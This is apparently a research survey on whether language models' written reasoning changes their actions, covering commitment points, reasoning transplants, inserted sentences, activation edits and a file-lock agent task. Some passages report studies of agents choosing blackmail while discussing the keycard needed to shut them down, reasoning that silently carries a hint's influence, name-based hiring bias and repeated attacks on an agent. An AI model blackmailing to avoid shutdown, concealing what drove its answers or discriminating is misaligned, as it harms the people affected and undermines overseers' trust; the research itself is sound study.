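These ratios come from runs that start at the beginning of a task, so they include variation from tools and from every later step as well as from reasoning. Measuring how much variation reasoning adds requires a comparison like Jia and colleagues', which uses the same prompts in both modes.

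How to divide a fixed number of runs depends on the question. For estimating an average score, more tasks are better than more repeats of each task. With 400 runs and typical variances, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) reports a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, in which the average success rate had a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as if they came from 400 separate tasks understated the error as 0.025.

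Measuring revision, by contrast, takes repeated runs of each prompt in both modes. Security testing needs repeats for a different reason, since an attacker can try again. Suppose a single attempt succeeds on four prompts at an average rate of 50%. If the individual rates are 1, 1, 0 and 0, 25 attempts at each prompt would still succeed on only half of them. If the rates are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, at least one of the 25 attempts would succeed on 98% of the prompts on average. When CAISI tried five attacks 25 times each on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

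## Replacing the reasoning while the prompt stays the same

If every rerun from a prompt ends in the same action, testing whether that action depends on the reasoning requires a different reasoning trace. An experimenter can supply one while keeping the prompt the same.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning in a small grid world while keeping the prompt the same. They gave the model reasoning from other decisions, added single sentences to its own reasoning, and edited its activations. Changing the reasoning text often changed the model's move, while editing the activations had much less effect.

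This is good evidence that the model's reasoning strongly affects its actions, but we can learn little from it about how often the model would write such reasoning itself. The model also had to choose a move immediately after the new text, and other experiments suggest that models often recover from a bad step if they can keep reasoning.

### How a move takes shape

The grid is nine cells by nine, drawn in text characters, with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal behind the door. At each step the model sees the whole grid and whether it holds the key, but not its earlier moves or reasoning. It writes a reasoning trace, then moves left, right, up or down. The layout never changes and there are only 142 possible situations, so a planning program can work out which moves lie on a shortest path.

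Okcu and colleagues tracked how each choice formed by cutting the reasoning trace at up to 80 points, adding a fixed ending to prompt the model for a move, and recording the probability of each of the four moves. They did this for 1,276 decisions, whose traces had a median length of 1,480 tokens.

Before any reasoning, the model gave the move it would eventually make an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 under a uniform distribution. It strongly favored moving right. The average was 0.66 for decisions that ended in a move right, but only 0.14 for those that ended in a move up or down. The average probability of the eventual move was 0.35 over the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 over the last quarter.

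Reasoning usually led to a move that was unlikely as a direct decision, which looks like revision on a large scale. But part of the rise comes from labelling each trace by the move it ended in, since a model that drifted at random toward one of the four moves would show a similar rise. GPT-OSS-20B also normally reasons before it answers, so the moves it was forced to make at the start may partly reflect an unfamiliar format.

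The data could help to rule out random drift. The prompt contains no history, so the model receives an identical prompt on every visit to the same situation. With 1,276 decisions across 142 situations, many decisions repeat an earlier prompt. If reasoning led to the same move on most visits to a situation, and that move was unlikely as a direct decision, the revision would be systematic.

### The commitment point

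Okcu and colleagues define the commitment point as the earliest cut after which the model's preferred move never changes again. If â(k) is the most probable move at cut k, the commitment point is

$$k^{*} = \min\{k : \hat a(k') = \hat a(k) \text{ for all } k' \ge k\}$$

The median commitment point was 0.49 of the way through the trace, and the model's preferred move changed six times on average before that point. The model mostly described the grid before then and mostly worked on the solution or stated its answer afterwards.

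In 753 decisions, the researchers found a sentence that settled on the final move and was not followed by any sentence naming a different one. In all but one of these decisions, the forced move had stabilised before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. Defining the sentence this way tends to place it late in the trace, which widens the gap. But 37% of all decisions had reached their commitment point before the trace first mentioned any move as an option.

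Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the same model settled on its answer at a similar point on mathematics, science and logic questions, 43% to 68% of the way through its reasoning depending on the question set. But the change was abrupt on these questions: the sentence that most raised the model's confidence typically raised it 4.6 times as much as the next most important sentence.

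Okcu and colleagues describe a more gradual process. The preferred move changed repeatedly, and the probability of the eventual move didn't stay above 0.8 until a median of 65% of the way through the trace, well after the median commitment point. These findings are better evidence than the average curve, which doesn't establish a gradual process because sharp jumps at different points in different traces would also average out to a smooth rise. The tasks may explain the difference, since a calculation can produce its answer in one line. Scalena and colleagues also excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning.

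A commitment point describes only the trace that the model wrote, so different text after that point could still change the action. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted half of the numbers after the point where the answer had settled, 28% of the final answers changed. Corruption before that point changed 73%.

### Moves that improve without a clearer view of the grid

Okcu and colleagues tested whether the model changes its preferred move when it corrects a mistake about its surroundings. They interrupted its reasoning with six questions, such as whether the cell to the left is a wall or whether the agent has the key. Across 682 changes of preferred move, the correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers remained correct.

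In three other decisions, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Because the researchers asked these questions separately, the model may have answered them using information it did not use to choose the move.

The researchers also tried to measure how well each move fit the information in the model's activations. Probes estimated the probability of each possible situation s. A technique called inverse reinforcement learning then assigned a value g to each situation, choosing values that best accounted for the model's own moves. If T(s, a) is the situation that results from taking move a in s, the belief-action gap is

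$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_s[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_s[g(T(s,a))]$$

This gap is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made, averaged over the situations that are possible according to the probes. In an example from the paper, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. In situations left out of the probes' training data, it fell from 0.316 to 0.199. But the probes became less accurate, identifying the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make moves more consistent with the available information without giving the model a more precise picture of the grid.

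The answers to the direct questions support this better than the gap does. The fitted values predicted only 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 45.2% of those made with it. The gap may therefore be larger before reasoning partly because the values describe the direct moves badly. Probe accuracy may have fallen because the probes read only the last three tokens before the move, when the model may be representing its next move more than its position.

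### Reasoning from another decision

In the transplant test, Okcu and colleagues followed the prompt from one decision, A, with part of the reasoning from another decision, B, that had ended in a different move. They made 396 such pairs, cut off B's reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length, and forced the model to choose a move. B's move had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 across the three cutoffs, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for A's.

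At the 90% cut, the model chose B's move in 68.9% of the pairs. It did so in 98.5% of control pairs, where the prompt and the reasoning led to the same move, so a conflicting prompt had some effect.

The map is always the same, so B's reasoning describes the walls correctly but may place the agent in the wrong cell or be wrong about the key or door. The model therefore often chose a move that suited a situation different from the one in its prompt. Telling it to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced move in only 5.8% of cases.

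The result for the shortest excerpts is puzzling. When a trace followed its own prompt, the eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of the trace. When a similar amount of text followed the wrong prompt, the probability was about 0.60 or higher, though the text should hardly be more persuasive in that case. The pairs may not have been typical. For example, if many of B's moves were to the right, the model's tendency to move right would raise the probability even if the reasoning had no effect.

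B's move was nearly as likely after 10% of the trace as after 90%. To know how much the transplanted reasoning contributed, we would therefore need the probability of B's move on prompt A with no reasoning.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that swapping the reasoning also changes which files an agent moves in a task with locked files. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, found that models can become harder to redirect during training. They tested successive saved versions of a model on household tasks, science experiments and tool calls. They replaced each trace with an excerpt, of varying length, from a randomly chosen trace that supported a different action, then forced the model to choose an action. Later versions kept the original prompt's action more often, especially when the excerpt was short.

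Liu and colleagues interpret this as growing reliance on the prompt. It could also mean the models got better at recognising irrelevant text. A random trace from a household task may discuss objects and rooms that don't appear in the current prompt, and a competent agent should ignore it. The borrowed reasoning in Okcu and colleagues' grid at least refers to the right map. The two results are also compatible, because a model can become harder to redirect over training and still follow the inserted trace most of the time.

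### What a transplant leaves out

A transplant tests only the link from reasoning to action, p(a|x,r). How often the agent takes an action in normal use also depends on the link from prompt to reasoning, p(r|x). If the model would almost never write B's reasoning on prompt A, B's move can be nearly certain after the transplant and still very rare without it.

In the grid world, the borrowed traces often place the agent in a different position from the one given in the prompt. A model that reads its prompt correctly will seldom make that mistake, so the test can show strong mediation even on prompts where the model's own reasoning never changes its move.

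If transplanted reasoning doesn't change the action, there are also two possible explanations. The action may not depend on the reasoning, or the model may have disregarded reasoning that obviously didn't fit the prompt. A fairer test would use traces that the model wrote for the same prompt but that reached different conclusions, although a strongly anchored prompt may not produce any.

### One sentence in favour of another move

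Okcu and colleagues' next test avoids the problem of mismatched pairs. They took 240 unfinished traces, kept each with its own prompt, and added one sentence before forcing the model to choose a move. One version of the sentence told the model to double-check and said that "the correct move here is" whichever move it currently ranked second. A neutral version named no move, and a third endorsed the move the model already preferred.

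The table covers the 201 cases where the suggested move was not the one that the model eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Choice switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

The neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of all cases, so the switches came from the content of the added sentences and not just from adding text. The supporting sentence raised the average probability of the preferred move from 0.757 to 0.989.

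Even a choice that looked settled was therefore easy to overturn through outside interference, but the model rarely overturned one on its own. Once the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move had an 8.9% chance of changing at any later point.

The test probably overstates how much the model weighs what it reads. The added sentence names a direction just before the model has to name one, so the model may simply repeat the last direction it saw. The arithmetic models that answered with the last number in a corrupted trace seem to have done something similar. In normal use, the model could compare the sentence with the grid before acting.

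von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave models that opportunity. They took mathematics, science and logic problems that nine reasoning models could all solve, and altered each model's trace at one of five points. In most versions they changed or added a single step, such as a false fact, a faulty calculation or a paragraph from Wikipedia. They then let the model continue reasoning eight times.

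In nearly all cases, most continuations still reached the correct answer, although early changes and smaller models led to more failures. Expressions of doubt became more common right after the change. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine into one trace, the model began its next sentence with "Wait, no" and returned to the wording of the problem.

Paraphrasing a trace without changing its meaning did more harm than most of the errors. The paraphrased text contained fewer expressions of doubt, the models continued in the same confident style, and accuracy fell. So a trace's wording, as well as its argument, can affect the outcome. In a transplant test, some of the effect of borrowed reasoning could come from how confident it sounds.

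Models can recover from altered reasoning more easily on these problems than in many agent decisions, because each problem has one correct answer that the model can work out again from the question. In the grid world, even without interference, the model's preferred move was off the shortest path at nearly a quarter of the cut points. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports that a GPT-4o agent usually kept its answer after its first reasoning step was contradicted, but this adds little because the results cover only 30 question-answering traces.

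### Edits to the activations

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's move by altering its activations at up to 12 tokens just before the forced choice. They knew that a classifier could use these activations to predict how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. The classifier's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for predictions based on the length of the trace.

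Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random vector of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the activations at all 12 tokens produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases in the layer where this worked best.

The contrast with the text experiments is large, but it isn't a fair comparison. The 12 tokens come at the end of a trace that is often more than a thousand tokens long, and the model can still read everything before them. The transplant replaced the whole trace up to the cut. The classifier also predicted how decided the model was, not which move it favoured, so its success doesn't show that the researchers were editing the right information. And they had no vector known to steer this model, which would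 have confirmed that the method could work. (Steering did change many tool calls in other models, but those researchers applied it throughout the reasoning.)

Information that a probe can read might not control an action, for several reasons. The model may have already finished using it, as with the country that Merin could still read at the end of the question. The model may also store the information in several places, so changing one copy has little effect.

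Another possibility is that the direction a probe finds has several functions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that a model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe could distinguish these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, though always guessing the more common kind would have scored 66.7%. None of 29 ways of steering improved the answers. The direction associated with these errors overlapped heavily with directions involved in answering correctly, and removing it reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions did not reduce accuracy.

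The best direction for reading information from a model may also be a poor one for changing it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested prompts with conflicting instructions, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text. The direction that best separated the cases steered the model poorly and caused refusals and repetition. Averaging the directions from separate probes, one for each type of conflict, worked better. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that information becomes easier to read as models grow and train, but edits along the same direction still have very little effect.

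A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information. Okcu and colleagues accept this and claim only that their particular edits gave little control over the move.

### Sentences that the model would have written itself

Much of the difficulty with these tests comes from using text the model wouldn't have written. Macar and colleagues addressed this in their blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They tried to discourage the harmful action by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model in another context. For comparison, they had the model continue its own trace many times and picked continuations that expressed the same kind of thought.

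The handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail or whistleblowing. The sentences the model had generated itself at that point in its trace had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour.

In the blackmail scenario, between 62% and 65% of the artificial sentences changed the model's plan in the next few lines, close to the 67% for its own sentences. The model seems to have returned to its original plan later, which a test that forces an immediate choice would not detect. This may help explain why a single handwritten sentence had a strong effect in the grid world but a weak one here. The grid sentence also named a specific move, while these sentences mostly expressed general reservations.

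After the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this", a model continued to discuss the keycard needed to shut it down. In another trace, the same model suggested that a third person might have the passcode, then wrote "However, that's speculative" and turned to warning the board about business risks. The model's own sentence fits the argument and makes clear what is in doubt, so its greater effect may come from being more specific as well as more natural. Artificial sentences were still less effective when chosen for their high probability under the model.

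The advantage of natural sentences may also depend on the task. In mathematics problems, the model ignored 32.3% of its own inserted sentences but only 9.2% of the handwritten ones. The researchers suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on their context than changes of strategy do.

Adding statements about self-preservation affected blackmail as little as removing them did, whether the sentences were artificial or the model's own. This result doesn't rule out a similar motive that affects the model without appearing in the trace.

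Macar and colleagues also ran a transplant that avoids most of the problems with the grid-world version. They gave a distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they chose a trace that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, added the trace back one sentence at a time, and had the model finish its reasoning 100 times from each point.

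Here the borrowed reasoning is about the right question, and the model is free to reject it. Even so, the model gave the wrong answer more often as more of the trace was restored, and usually no single sentence caused the change. The hint had influenced the answer through many small choices in the reasoning, and that influence remained after the hint was removed. One of those choices was whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint.

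The researchers selected questions where the hint had an effect, so the experiment doesn't show how common such effects are. But it does show that the hint changed the reasoning the model wrote, and that this reasoning changed the answer even without the hint. The reasoning therefore mediated the hint's effect, although a reader of the trace would not learn what had caused the answer.

A similar process may affect hiring decisions. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate, changing only the name on each of eight résumés to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Differences in what the model wrote about the candidates statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between its decisions for Black women and White men. That figure comes from a regression, which can't establish that the sentences caused the decisions. Resampling gave some direct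 support. Sentences that made an interview more likely tended to appear more often for the Black female candidates, but the correlation was only 0.25.

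## Actions that have to be worked out from a changing situation

The grid world had a fixed layout, and every prompt showed the agent where it was. In many agent tasks, the prompt doesn't state the current situation, so the agent has to work it out from a series of events. If reasoning often revises actions anywhere, it should do so in these tasks, because an agent that decides directly has little opportunity to work out the situation first.

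The most detailed test is a small file-system task in *Computation, Not Memory*, by Mouseli and Moayedi. Reasoning greatly reduced rule-breaking, and the agent's moves followed the reasoning closely. The usual theoretical explanation, that written steps allow more computation, accounts for only part of the result. Without reasoning, most of the violations by one of the two models involved files that its prompt plainly showed to be locked.

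### What written steps add

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can combine information from all the earlier tokens, but only by using results from the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many results can build on one another before the model produces its next token. Once the model produces a token, that token becomes input to the first layer, and the next pass can build on it.

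Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that written steps can expand the range of problems a transformer can solve. Without them, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, such a transformer cannot simulate some finite-state machines, which are simple devices that track a current state and update it after each input. A transformer can simulate any of these machines if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length, but the gain is small if it grows only with the logarithm of the length. A more recent overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), notes that essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps in TC⁰.

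Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer can evaluate any circuit of T logic gates in T written steps, because it can write down the output of one gate per step and read it back later. They also trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a series of reorderings of five items. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, no better than picking one of the five at random. Models that wrote out the intermediate orders did well even with few layers.

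### What the theory leaves open

These proofs concern what a transformer with the right weights could do on the hardest inputs, and a trained model may fall well short of that. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead considers average performance. It defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If only a tiny share of inputs requires a long computation, the ceiling is close to 100%, and a model may do well without any reasoning.

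He and colleagues proved that, on one version of the reordering task, a transformer can do no better than guess once the input is long enough if its trace is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content. The proof doesn't require the trace to be readable or to give the model's real reasons.

It is unknown how accurate a model could be on ordinary benchmarks without a reasoning trace. Erasing the traces of open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. These models relied on their traces, but a differently trained model might not need to.

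*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates the limit for particular models by bounding the longest sequence of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that each can perform between one readable token and the next. At the maximum input length, this sequence is at most 4,490 operations long for Gemma 3 1B and at most 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. A single step of ordinary reasoning may take many such operations.

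*SanSi* (2026) reports a far smaller number for Qwen3.5-4B, which the researchers trained to answer problems with up to eight dependent steps in a single pass. In one kind of problem, each person in a chain says that another person lies or tells the truth, and the model must decide whether the last one is truthful. Its accuracy stayed at 75% or above only up to three steps.

In principle, the answer to such a problem depends only on whether the number of accusations of lying is odd or even. Given enough numerical precision, a transformer can work this out in parallel rather than in sequence, and Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough when they trained a model for it. The theory doesn't predict failure on these problems, yet Qwen3.5-4B failed on all but the shortest. Only an experiment can show whether a given model needs written steps for a given task.

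### Moving files while the locks change

Mouseli and Moayedi built a task that also involves odd and even counts. An agent manages three log files and a report. Each is in one of two folders and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to the archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end.

The first message states every file's lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file and announces which file it was, but not the new value. The agent gives one command per turn, for at most eight turns, and can use a turn to check a lock. If 1 means locked and 0 means unlocked, then

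$$\text{lock now} = (\text{last stated lock} + \text{toggles since then}) \bmod 2$$

In one episode, the file beta.log started locked (1). After the fourth command, the background job toggled it to (1 + 1) mod 2 = 0, so the agent could move it. Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, used a turn to check the lock before moving the file. The job then toggled beta.log again. The last stated value was now the 0 from the agent's check, and (0 + 1) mod 2 = 1, so the file was locked again.

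The main measure is the violation rate, the share of attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked file. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 22.8% without reasoning and between 1.4% and 2.3% with it, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was 15.2% without reasoning and between 3.4% and 4.8% with it.

The agents didn't achieve this by avoiding the task, since the share of episodes that Qwen3-8B completed without breaking a rule rose from 44% to about 75%, and for Qwen3.5-9B it rose from 35% to between 53% and 65%. The agents weren't more careless about checking without reasoning, either. Qwen3-8B checked locks about three times per episode without reasoning and only about one and a half times with it.

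### Reasoning written now and reasoning kept from earlier

An agent's earlier traces can stay in its prompt or be removed after each turn, as Qwen's chat format does by default. The researchers compared three settings: keeping only the agent's commands, keeping the commands and the short replies around them, and keeping everything, including the traces. Every setting kept all the announcements and commands in the prompt, so the agent could always work out the locks again. The table gives the violation rates, including those from a longer version of the task with sixteen turns and seven toggles.

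| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning, only commands kept | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning, replies kept | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning, traces kept | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

For Qwen3-8B in the shorter episodes, writing reasoning at each turn lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, even though the software deleted each trace before the next turn. Keeping the traces lowered it by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. Writing reasoning also had the larger effect for Qwen3.5-9B, at 10.4 points compared with 1.4 for keeping the traces, but these estimates are less certain.

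Kept traces were more useful in the longer episodes, where they lowered the rate by 2.8 points (95% CI 0.6 to 5.1). They also made new reasoning much shorter. In the eight-turn episodes, Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters per turn when it could see its earlier traces and about 8,300 when it couldn't. The researchers note that old reasoning may matter more for agents whose software removes or summarises earlier observations.

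Earlier text also helped when the agent had to act without reasoning. On 400 saved prompts, Qwen3-8B broke the rule 21 times when it saw only its earlier commands, but 5 times when it also saw its replies and traces. For Qwen3.5-9B, the count fell from 39 to 5. Most of the benefit came from short remarks in the replies rather than the long traces. The agents also became more passive. With earlier traces but no new reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B made 24 permitted moves of log files, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh and saw only its earlier commands.

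### Notes that go out of date

An earlier reply kept in the prompt can also mislead the agent. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi found 150 points where an earlier reply had correctly stated whether a file was locked. They then compared the agent's next command with and without an announcement that the background job had just toggled that file's lock. The toggle locked the file in half of the cases and unlocked it in the other half. The table shows how often the agent moved the file, out of 75 cases, with its earlier replies in the prompt.

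| Model and mode | Toggle locks the file: moves without → with toggle | Toggle unlocks the file: moves without → with toggle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 36 → 31 | 3 → 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 52 → 21 | 0 → 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 33 → 17 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 40 → 1 | 0 → 8 |

Without reasoning, the announcement had little effect on Qwen3-8B, which moved the file 36 times when it was unlocked and 31 times after the toggle had locked it. This was largely due to the old note, since the model moved the newly locked file only 10 times without the earlier replies. With reasoning, both models responded much more to the announcement.

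After a toggle that locked the file, reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's forbidden moves from 31 to 21. The drop from 52 to 21 can make this improvement look larger than it was. Qwen3.5-9B's forbidden moves fell from 17 to 1, often because it checked the file instead.

In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors, the file had changed at least once earlier in the episode, and the trace wrongly concluded that it was unlocked. In 11 of these traces, the model made this mistake despite noting that the job had toggled the file "again". The researchers then labelled each announcement with the command it followed. In a rerun, the agent made 26 forbidden moves with the old wording and 13 with the labels. The labels had no clear effect without reasoning. These errors arose in the link from prompt to reasoning, since the agent drew the wrong conclusion and then acted on it.

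### Filler, another history and a correct table

Agents that reason soon end up in different situations from agents that don't, so comparing whole episodes can't isolate the effect of reasoning on a single decision. The researchers took 400 saved prompts for each model and varied only the text between the prompt and the command. The table gives violations and attempts on these prompts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
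|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as many as the trace had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots didn't lower the rate. They gave the model more tokens to process but no intermediate results to build on. Fluent reasoning from another episode of the same kind of task didn't lower it either. The benefit came from what the model wrote about its own situation.

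The percentages make revision look more common than it was. On most of the 400 prompts, neither version of the agent tried to move or delete a file. The model's own reasoning prevented between four and five violations per 100 decisions. That count excludes other changes, such as moving a permitted file instead of checking it, so the agent could have revised more commands than this.

The most surprising result came from the control that gave the agent a correct table, so that it didn't have to track the files itself. With the table, Qwen3-8B broke the rule more often in total, and it often moved a file that the table listed as locked. The table seems to have led it to move files instead of checking locks. It checked a lock on 18 prompts, down from 155, and moved a file on 148, up from 79.

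In many of its errors in the original episodes, the direct agent moved a file that was listed as locked in the prompt, with no toggles to count. Of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files, 106 involved a file whose last stated value was "locked" and which had not changed since. Reasoning therefore seems to help the model work out the current state of locks that have changed, as the theory would suggest, and also apply the rule to locks it could simply have looked up.

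### Swapping the reasoning between two histories

To test the link from reasoning to action, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of prompts that were identical except for one file's initial lock value. Nothing later in the history mentioned that lock, so the agent could move the file in one version but not in the other. The model wrote reasoning for each version, and the researchers swapped the two traces. This avoids a weakness of the grid-world transplants, because the swapped reasoning is wrong about only one fact.

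With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B did not move the locked file in any of the 114 pairs. Given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of them. With that same reasoning, it moved the file in 45 pairs when the file was unlocked, so the prompt made almost no difference. Similarly, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the swap, the same number as when the file was unlocked.

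This is strong mediation, but as in the grid world, the agent had to act immediately on a trace it didn't write for that prompt.

In a smaller edit, the researchers reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock, such as "beta.log is locked". Whether the agent moved the file changed in only one pair. In one edited trace, Qwen3.5-9B's list described alpha.log as unlocked but still included "don't touch", and the agent left the file alone. The action seems to follow the conclusion or plan in the trace, not each fact along the way. Correcting a false statement in an agent's reasoning might therefore not change what the agent does.

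### When the lock has changed

The next test repeated the swap on pairs where the background job had toggled the file once, so the opening value was out of date. The models behaved differently on these pairs. The table shows how often each model moved the file, with columns labeled by the file's current lock.

| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B, locked now | Qwen3-8B, unlocked now | Qwen3.5-9B, locked now | Qwen3.5-9B, unlocked now |
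|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 122 | 4 of 122 | 98 of 303 | 13 of 303 |
| Own | 4 of 122 | 37 of 122 | 7 of 303 | 12 of 303 |
| Written for the other version | 39 of 122 | 4 of 122 | 12 of 303 | 7 of 303 |

Without reasoning, both models followed the outdated value and moved the file more often when it was locked. Reasoning reversed this for Qwen3-8B, which is the clearest revision in the study. Qwen3-8B rarely moved the newly unlocked file when it decided directly, but did so about nine times as often when it reasoned on the same prompts. The swap reversed the pattern again.

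Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning prevented most of the forbidden moves but didn't lead the model to make more correct ones or check the file more often. The model seems to have become cautious about changed files without working out their new state. Its traces on the 400 saved prompts were much shorter than Qwen3-8B's, with a median of 162 tokens compared with 1,717, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference in the models' behavior.

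The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B here because both of its traces usually led to leaving the file alone after a toggle. On a matching set of 303 pairs without a toggle, the swap made it move the locked file 155 times. Its actions could depend on its reasoning just as strongly in both sets, even though its traces reached a narrower range of conclusions after a toggle.

The researchers also asked the models directly whether a file was locked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.99 for files that had not changed since their last stated value, but only 0.28 after an odd number of toggles. A score that far below 0.5 means the model was mostly repeating the outdated value. Its own reasoning raised the score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 with or without reasoning, which is consistent with its traces often not settling the file's new state.

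Activations didn't reveal the lock any more clearly. Probes on Qwen3-8B averaged 79% accuracy across locked and unlocked files, while a classifier that only counted words averaged 77%. The early readings of tool calls lacked this comparison. The model's answer about a lock and its decision to move the file also depended on different parts of the prompt, so a reliable reading of one wouldn't necessarily explain the other.

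### Easy and hard questions

The lock task shows that reasoning can revise an action, but it does not cleanly compare easy and hard decisions. The best evidence on difficulty comes from question answering rather than agent tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that often take several steps. It studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, both much larger than the models in the lock task.

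At successive points in each trace, they tried to identify the model's final answer in three ways. A probe read the activations so far, the model gave a forced answer, and a second model checked whether the text had indicated an answer yet. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were usually correct from the start, well before the text indicated an answer. On the harder questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

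The researchers summarised this as the difference between how fast the probe improved and how fast the text reader did. A value near zero means the answer appeared in the activations and in the text at a similar rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast between recall and hard questions was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

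In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order." The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, about Python code, the model first favored an answer that suited Python 2. Its reasoning then took into account that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point as the text.

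How difficult a question is depends on the model. On the same recall questions, the probe could decode the full DeepSeek-R1's answer early in the trace. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

Visible second thoughts were also somewhat informative. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on recall questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Those traces contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, realisations and reversals per step as the others. But Boppana and colleagues couldn't reliably match individual second thoughts to changes in the probe's prediction, so a single "wait" in a trace is weak evidence of whether the answer is changing.

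These results concern how the prompt affects the model's reasoning. They suggest that an easy question leaves few possible answers, so the reasoning seldom arrives at a new one. They don't show whether the model would ignore a different reasoning trace, because the researchers didn't replace any reasoning.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

Scalena and colleagues, who also studied question answering rather than agents, found that model family mattered more than difficulty. In a Gemma 4 model, the sentence that most increased confidence in the final answer came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the question set. In GPT-OSS-20B, it came much later.

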